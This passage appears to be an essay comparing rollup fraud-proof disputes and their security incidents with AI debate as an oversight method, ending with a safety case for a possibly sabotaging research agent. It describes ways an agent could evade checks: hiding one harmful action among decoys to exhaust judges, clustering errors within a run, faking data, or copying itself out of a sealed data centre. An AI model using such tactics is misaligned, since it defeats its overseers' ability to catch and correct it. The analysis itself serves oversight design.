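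More rounds also give the judge more to read. Kenton and colleagues reduced the critic's reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. This penalty for taking up the judge's attention resembles a bond for each move in a dispute, except that it applied even when the critic was right.

### More work than anyone can check

An outsider can't flood debate training the way an attacker can flood a rollup, because the developer decides how many questions to ask, how many debates to hold and how long each one lasts, and can stop training if the judges fall behind. A debater could still try to overwhelm the judge with many claims in one debate, but limiting the debate's length and the number of disputed claims reduces that risk.

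The developer has less control once people are using the model. Suppose a company's AI agents produce 100,000 reports a day, of which 1,000 contain a serious error. A critic reads them all, finds 800 of the errors and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct reports, or 1,980. That makes 2,780 disputes, but the company's human judges can settle only 500 a day. If they choose at random, they will see about 144 of the 1,000 errors.

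The company needs a rule for the other 2,280 disputed reports, which nobody has settled. If it accepted them after a deadline, 656 errors that its critic had already found would go through. If it held them back until someone judged them, the backlog would grow by 2,280 a day, and most of the delayed reports would be correct. This resembles the choice between BoLD, where a defender without enough money can lose, and Cartesi's tournaments, where users may have to wait for months.

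The company has some options that an open blockchain doesn't. It knows which agents belong to it and can limit how much they produce. At the same error rates, 500 judgements a day would be enough for about 18,000 reports. The company could also improve the critic. If the critic wrongly objected to only 0.5% of correct reports, there would be 1,295 disputes, and the judges could settle 39% of them instead of 18%. Like Shoup's hybrid, the company could also switch to a more thorough check when one piece of work attracts many objections, such as having an expert read a whole contract instead of ruling on ten disputed clauses separately.

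Bonds would be harder to copy. An attacker who floods a rollup with false claims loses money on each one. But an agent could hide one harmful action among hundreds that looked suspicious and were harmless. The critic would object to these, the judges would correctly find nothing wrong, and a penalty for false claims would never apply. The company could reserve some of the judges' time for cases chosen at random from all the agents' work, so that no agent could use up all the judges' time with decoys, but that would leave less time for the cases that looked most dangerous.

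## Faults in deployed systems and how operators responded

An honest challenger with enough time and money can still lose if the dispute software is faulty. Auditors have found serious faults in successive versions of Optimism's fraud proofs. No known theft has exploited them, and operators have kept the power to cancel a wrong result before money leaves the rollup.

### Optimism's first system

In the spring of 2021, three auditors spent seven weeks examining Optimism's original contracts. OpenZeppelin (2021), the security company they worked for, reported four critical flaws:

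- A challenger could "prove" that a correct result was fraudulent. Transactions reached the rollup either through its operator or through a queue on Ethereum, and the contract didn't check which route the challenger named. Naming the wrong one could change the outcome when the contract reran the transaction.
- The code that looked up accounts in a Merkle tree sometimes treated a partial match as a full one. The contract could then update the wrong account and uphold a false accusation.
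- After certain transactions, anyone could alter the contract's working copy of the state and stop an honest challenger from completing a proof.
- A transaction could exceed the intended limit on how much extra work it created for a fraud proof.

The contract could therefore rule against an honest proposer or in favor of a dishonest one. Optimism fixed all four flaws but later scrapped the system. Optimism's chains lacked fault proofs for years, according to cryptonewz (2024), even though their security was supposed to come from Ethereum. Users had to trust an approved proposer and a Guardian, who could remove a bad result during a waiting period.

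### The launch of June 2024 and the retreat in August

Optimism launched its fault-proof system on 10 June 2024. Before the vote on the launch, the reviewer Zach Obront put the chance of critical bugs in the dispute game at more than 80%, because the code was very complex and unaudited. Mofi replied on behalf of OP Labs, a company that develops Optimism's software, in *Protocol Upgrade #7*, writing that this stage was meant to put fault proofs into use "without requiring perfection".

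maurelian's *OP Labs Audit Framework* explains how OP Labs decided what to audit. Developers ask whether a failure could destroy the project or only harm its reputation, and whether it could cause people to lose assets or only interrupt the service. Outside audits are mainly for code that could destroy the project by losing people's assets. OP Labs put the dispute game in a lower category because the Guardian could cancel a wrong result before anyone withdrew money. It therefore held an audit contest for the safety nets but didn't commission a full audit of the game. Optimism acknowledged that Offchain Labs found an error in the game's clocks before launch.

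Three outside reviews of the fault proof system, by Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena, then found more bugs. Mofi, in *Upgrade Proposal #10*, lists them with Optimism's own ratings. These were the most serious:

| Flaw | Possible result | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The contract gave the wrong block number to the program that replays a dispute | An attacker could defeat a correct claim about block 13 with a computation that ran on to block 14 | High |
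| The simulated computer didn't check the bounds of some memory requests | A program could overwrite its own instructions | High |
| Anyone could request a calculation from Ethereum with too little gas | An "out of gas" error could replace a correct piece of evidence | Medium |
| Large pieces of evidence could skip their own challenge period | An attacker could insert false data into a dispute | Medium |
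| That challenge period was longer than the extra time on a player's clock | An honest challenger could be on the winning side and still lose bonds | Medium |

In the first bug, the contract calculated a block number from the position in the dispute instead of using the one in the proposer's claim (Code4rena, 2024). The program therefore didn't stop at the claimed block, and its result differed from the correct claim. Bisection would have worked as designed, but it would have been applied to the wrong computation.

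Cantina rated the memory flaw "Critical", while OP Labs listed it as high because it believed protections in the Go programming language made an attack infeasible. One group of voters called the lower rating misleading.

In mid-August, the Optimism Foundation switched to its fallback, in which only a trusted proposer could post results, although nobody had exploited any of the bugs, as reported in The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). The switch cancelled all pending withdrawals, and users had to prove them again. A withdrawal begun six days before the repair would take 13 days in total. The Granite upgrade, scheduled for 11 September, fixed the bugs and reopened the system to other proposers.

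The auditors had missed some problems too. For example, the simulated computer had only about 1.1 gigabytes of usable memory and never freed any. It had run out of memory on a test network and come close on the main one. OP Labs argued that this supported its approach, because developers learn things from a running system that audits don't reveal.

Some delegates who vote on Optimism's upgrades disagreed in the discussion under *Upgrade Proposal #10*. L2BEAT's governance team supported the repairs but warned that repeated fallbacks would damage confidence in the design. An attacker could exploit such doubts without finding a bug, by posting a false claim, backing it with a lot of money and announcing that they knew a flaw that would make every defender lose. Nobody could tell whether this was a bluff, so people might refuse to contribute to the defence.

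### Steps that Ethereum could not check

Optimism later disclosed several more flaws, some of which could prevent the referee from checking the last step. To save work, Optimism's simulated computer passes certain cryptographic operations that take a lot of computation to Ethereum. If the rollup accepts an input too large for an Ethereum transaction, Ethereum can't run the operation and an honest party can't finish its proof.

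OP Labs fixed one case in the Granite upgrade by limiting input to the ecPairing operation to 112,687 bytes, a limit far above any known use. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two more. In the first, an operation ignored surplus input, so an attacker could add enough of it to make the step impossible to check. The second came from Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, which reduced how much gas a single transaction could use, so a step that used to fit in one transaction might no longer fit. The second problem affected only test networks, but it shows that a change to the main chain can break a rollup's fraud proofs even when the rollup itself hasn't changed.

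Optimism left another bug in place until its next scheduled upgrade. According to Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure*, the bug was in how the software loaded transaction data and could make the wrong side win a dispute. Optimism considered an emergency repair unnecessary because an attacker would have needed about 300 ether in bonds to reach the last step of the dispute, and the Security Council could have cancelled the result. In April 2026, Optimism also released a required update with "important security fixes" to the software that honest challengers run.

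### Celo and the shared proof code

Different rollups often use the same code, so one bug can affect many of them. Kona, a program that computes a rollup's correct state from its posted transactions, was a fallback on Optimism's chains, but other proof systems already relied on it. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) says an audit reported three faults on 27 January. Developers shared the fixes privately from 19 February and published them on 26 March.

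Celo, a rollup whose disputes depend on validity proofs, upgraded its dispute contract through its Security Council on 28 April. Celo (2026) describes two vulnerabilities. Whoever posted transactions could have compressed them in a way that made valid proofs fail. A dishonest proposer could also have started from a false earlier state and produced a valid proof of a wrong result. Both attacks needed a privileged role, which limited the risk during the 33 days between the fix's publication, which revealed the nature of the bug, and Celo's upgrade.

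### No known fraud to stop

There seems to be no public record of a large rollup stopping a real theft attempt through an open challenge. Open challenges are fairly new. Base, for example, introduced them only in October 2024.

The lack of known thefts is some evidence that false claims rarely become final. At one claim an hour, Arbitrum One has had about 16,000 claims since it opened validation to everyone in February 2025. Anyone can recompute these claims from public data, so someone would probably have noticed if a false one had become final. If every claim carried the same independent risk of such a failure, seeing none in 16,000 claims would put that risk below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

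But we can't infer from this how often an open challenge would stop a determined thief, because a success rate can't be estimated if nobody has tried. Bonds and watchful challengers may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have expected a council to cancel their winnings, or found easier targets.

Testing before launch is useful but limited. Optimism tried its system internally, in a public alpha release and on a test network before the launch. These trials tested only the attacks that somebody had thought of, and all of them missed the bug that could defeat a correct claim.

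### Cancelling a wrong verdict

Optimism can tolerate bugs in its dispute game because the winner can't withdraw money at once. Base, whose rollup used the same design, describes an "air gap" between the end of a dispute and the payout. On Base this was 3.5 days. During that time, the Guardian has three options:

- It can blacklist a single dispute, which leaves withdrawals based on other results unaffected.
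- It can switch the system to approved proposers, which forces users to prove their pending withdrawals again.
- It can pause all withdrawals.

Blacklisting also costs the attacker their bonds. On Optimism, the Security Council holds the Guardian role, and the Foundation can act quickly as Deputy Guardian unless the council removes it. Optimism's *The Fault Proof System is available for the OP Stack* (2024) calls these powers temporary training wheels.

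The delay works only if someone notices the error in time. The council needed 10 of its 13 members to act, and Obront worried that an attacker might take four of them offline for a few days. The remaining nine could not have stopped the false withdrawal.

### Councils that can override the protocol

An override reintroduces a trusted party into a system designed to avoid one. Members who can cancel a false result can also cancel a true one, and if they can replace the contracts, they can do almost anything. When an override needs approval from ten of 13 members, abusing it takes ten dishonest members, but four absent or dishonest members can block its proper use. Raising the threshold makes abuse harder, but it also makes emergencies more dangerous because fewer members are needed to block a response.

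How much users have to trust the council also depends on how often the fraud proofs fail. One Optimism delegate, citing Buterin, argued that if bugs are rare, users need only about a quarter of the members to be honest, which is enough to block an improper override. If the system is often in fallback, users need more than three quarters to be honest, which defeats the purpose of having fraud proofs.

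Arbitrum's council showed how far such powers reach in April 2026. An attacker had stolen about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial application, and held 30,766 ether of it, worth about $71.1 million, on Arbitrum One. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the response:

1. The council replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send a transaction in another account's name.
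2. It used this version to send the attacker's ether to a frozen address, without the attacker's key.
3. It restored the original contract as part of the same action.

Releasing the frozen ether requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. Arbitrum dates the freeze to the evening of 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared early that morning, so the freeze must have happened on the night of 20 April.

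A fraud proof could not have recovered the money, because the rollup had processed the attacker's transactions correctly. Most replies on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the rescue, but several pointed out that nine of the council's 12 members could use the same method against anyone, and asked for published rules on when they may do so. By early November, nine members had approved another such action, this time to move about $30 million linked to a hack of the exchange Binance, according to Brooks (2026) in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.

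Defenders of councils can reply that a public vote would have taken too long and these cases involved clear thefts. That supports some emergency power, but not unlimited power. A council that could only pause withdrawals or cancel a disputed result would still protect users from most bugs in the proofs, and it couldn't take money from an account.

### Base's two kinds of proof

Rollups can reduce their dependence on a council by using several proof systems and calling on the council only when the proofs disagree. Base moved in this direction with its Azul upgrade in May 2026. Base says it left interactive fault proofs because withdrawals took at least seven days and an attacker might exhaust the challengers' funds. It adds that centralised safeguards reduce the risk of such an attack but aren't a long-term answer.

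The new system usually works as follows:

1. A program inside secure hardware, a protected enclave on Amazon's servers, recomputes the rollup's result and signs it.
2. The proposer posts the signed result to Ethereum with a bond.
3. Anyone can recompute the result. If it is wrong, they can submit a zero-knowledge proof, the kind of validity proof Base uses, to overturn it and collect the bond.
4. If nobody objects, the result becomes final after the long waiting period. If someone adds a zero-knowledge proof that supports it, the wait falls to one day.

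If the hardware proof and the zero-knowledge proof contradict each other, the zero-knowledge proof prevails and the contract disables the faulty prover, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. The new proofs were live by 21 May. Withdrawals with only one proof still took seven days at first, and Base later cut the wait to five. A proposal normally starts with only the hardware proof, so a one-day withdrawal depends on someone paying for the zero-knowledge proof. Base has replaced bisection, but a result with one proof still relies on an honest challenger.

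Two proof systems help most if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets a false result through. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both systems fail is 0.01%. But if both run the same program, and that program has a 0.5% chance of containing such a flaw, the total risk is about 0.51%. abn06 (2026), a participant in a bug contest that Base held before the launch, raised this problem, noting that the secure hardware could run Kona correctly and still sign a wrong result if Kona was wrong. The report was classed only as an "Insight", but the point holds because both kinds of proof confirm that a program ran, not that the program was correct.

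Another report to the contest, published by Immunefi, concerned the open challenge path on Base's test network. The contract expected one result for every 30 blocks, but the proof service produced one for every ten. The contract would therefore have rejected the proof a challenger needed to overturn a false claim, even if each part worked correctly by itself.

### Faults in direct proofs

Validity proofs need no challenger, but the software that checks them can also be wrong. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports the same serious bug in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The bug let a dishonest prover make the verifier accept proofs of false statements, such as the claim that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample.

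In the original form of these proofs, the prover commits to some values and the verifier then asks an unpredictable question about them. On a blockchain, no verifier is there to ask, so the software derives the question by hashing the prover's commitments. This method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, is safe only if the hash covers every value that the later check uses, and all six systems left some of those values out.

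Suppose the verifier accepts two numbers, x and y, if x + ry equals a total fixed by the earlier commitments. The true values are x = 3 and y = 4, and the question is r = 5, so the total is 23. A prover who knows r in advance can claim x = 13 and y = 2, which also give 23. If the prover had to choose these false values before learning r, the values would pass only if r happened to be 5, which is very unlikely because a real system picks r from an enormous range.

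The repairs took one or two lines of code. Four teams fixed their systems within a week of OtterSec's report, while one of the other two took about three months and the other about four. OtterSec gives several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the version with a live verifier and leave the hashing to programmers. Each part of a large system may rely on another part to include a value in the hash, and every extra hash makes the system slower. Ordinary tests miss the bug because they run an honest prover, and random changes to a proof almost never produce a successful forgery.

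Similar faults have reached working rollups. Scroll, which uses validity proofs, made an emergency upgrade in February 2026 after an outside researcher reported a critical flaw in its prover. Scroll (2026) says that its developers made the repair in private and published it only after the upgrade. In November, Scroll learned that someone could reuse a valid proof with different public inputs to finalise a false state. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) reports that the repair took a week and that nobody had exploited the flaw. An attacker would have needed either an approved prover's role or access to a mode that opens to others only after seven days without a finalised result. The list of approved provers therefore protected Scroll from this bug, although such lists also weaken a rollup by excluding honest challengers.

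In October 2026, the developers of SP1, which Base uses for its zero-knowledge proofs, fixed a flaw that could make one of SP1's verifiers accept an invalid proof. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that the flaw affected certain proofs sent directly to a verifier written in the programming language Rust, which is not the kind of program that Ethereum runs as a contract.

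The underlying cryptography can also weaken. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* on 6 December that today's computers can attack a system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. The Ethereum Foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe.

### A safety case for debate

An AI developer who relies on debate would have to plan for wrong verdicts, much as rollup operators plan for errors in their proofs. Buhl and colleagues set out what the developer would need to show in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking data.

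The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
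| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can | Further training brings little improvement, and tests show that the model isn't avoiding good strategies | Nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable |
| A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long debate covering every argument, plus trials with human judges | Some arguments are unstable, and people make systematic errors |
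| The share of wrong answers stays small during use | Debate continues on every answer and action, and developers regularly retrain the model on the verdicts | Retraining comes too late if one error can do great harm |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions successful sabotage would take | A more capable model may need fewer, or may mislead without saying anything false |

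Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They limit it to factual and conceptual questions about AI research, partly because they expect less human bias there than on questions of value. The third and fourth claims also require a low-stakes setting, in which a few errors cannot do much damage.

Continued training corrects the model in such a setting. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions before the next retraining and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned model grows at most in proportion to ρk√T, so four times as many decisions would only double this limit. But debate is an imperfect signal, and if it leaves an error rate of ε′, the limit gains another term, ρε′T, which grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. If an error can cost $1,000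 and the model gets 0.1% of a million decisions wrong, this term alone is $1 million.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. It will take at least one bad action in 63% of runs, but ten or more in only about one run in nine million. The developer could accept this error rate if sabotage required ten bad actions, but not if it required only one.

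The calculation is less reassuring if the errors aren't independent. An agent could behave perfectly in nine runs, take ten bad actions in the tenth, and still have an average error rate of 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues stress that separate runs must not be able to coordinate, which is why the developers reset the data centre. The developers would also need either evidence that errors don't cluster within a run or retraining frequent enough to interrupt the clusters.

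### Harm that a later correction cannot undo

A rollup corrects a false result before it does harm, whereas retraining corrects a model after it has acted. A false balance on a rollup does no harm until the contract on Ethereum pays out. If the contract wrongly upholds a claim that Mallory owns Alice's ether, the Guardian can still cancel the result during the air gap, so Alice is delayed but keeps her ether.

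Suppose instead that an AI agent deletes a company's only copy of a database. An hour later, the developer learns from a debate that this was wrong and retrains the model. Retraining makes the agent less likely to delete another database, but it doesn't recover the first one. Retraining more often wouldn't have helped, because a single decision did all the damage. In the formula, ρ is so large that the loss is unacceptable even with k at its minimum of one.

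The sealed data centre is closer to a delayed payout, because the developers can discard the agent's mistakes before anyone uses the results. But this protection doesn't cover anything that leaves the data centre. A researcher who has read a persuasive false argument can't forget it, and if the agent copied itself to an outside computer, resetting the data centre wouldn't remove the copy. Arbitrum's council could recover stolen ether only because it controlled the contracts that determine ownership on Arbitrum One, and even then it reached only about a quarter of what Kelp DAO had lost.

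For higher stakes, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent carries them out. This would restore some of the protection of a challenge period, though they are far from confident that it would be enough. Some wrong actions would still pass, and there would be no air gap after the verdict unless the developer added one. For a bank transfer or a software release, the developer could hold an approved action for another day so that a person could cancel it. An agent defending a network against a live attack couldn't wait that long, so the developer might have to restrict it to actions that someone can reverse, such as disconnecting a server instead of wiping it.
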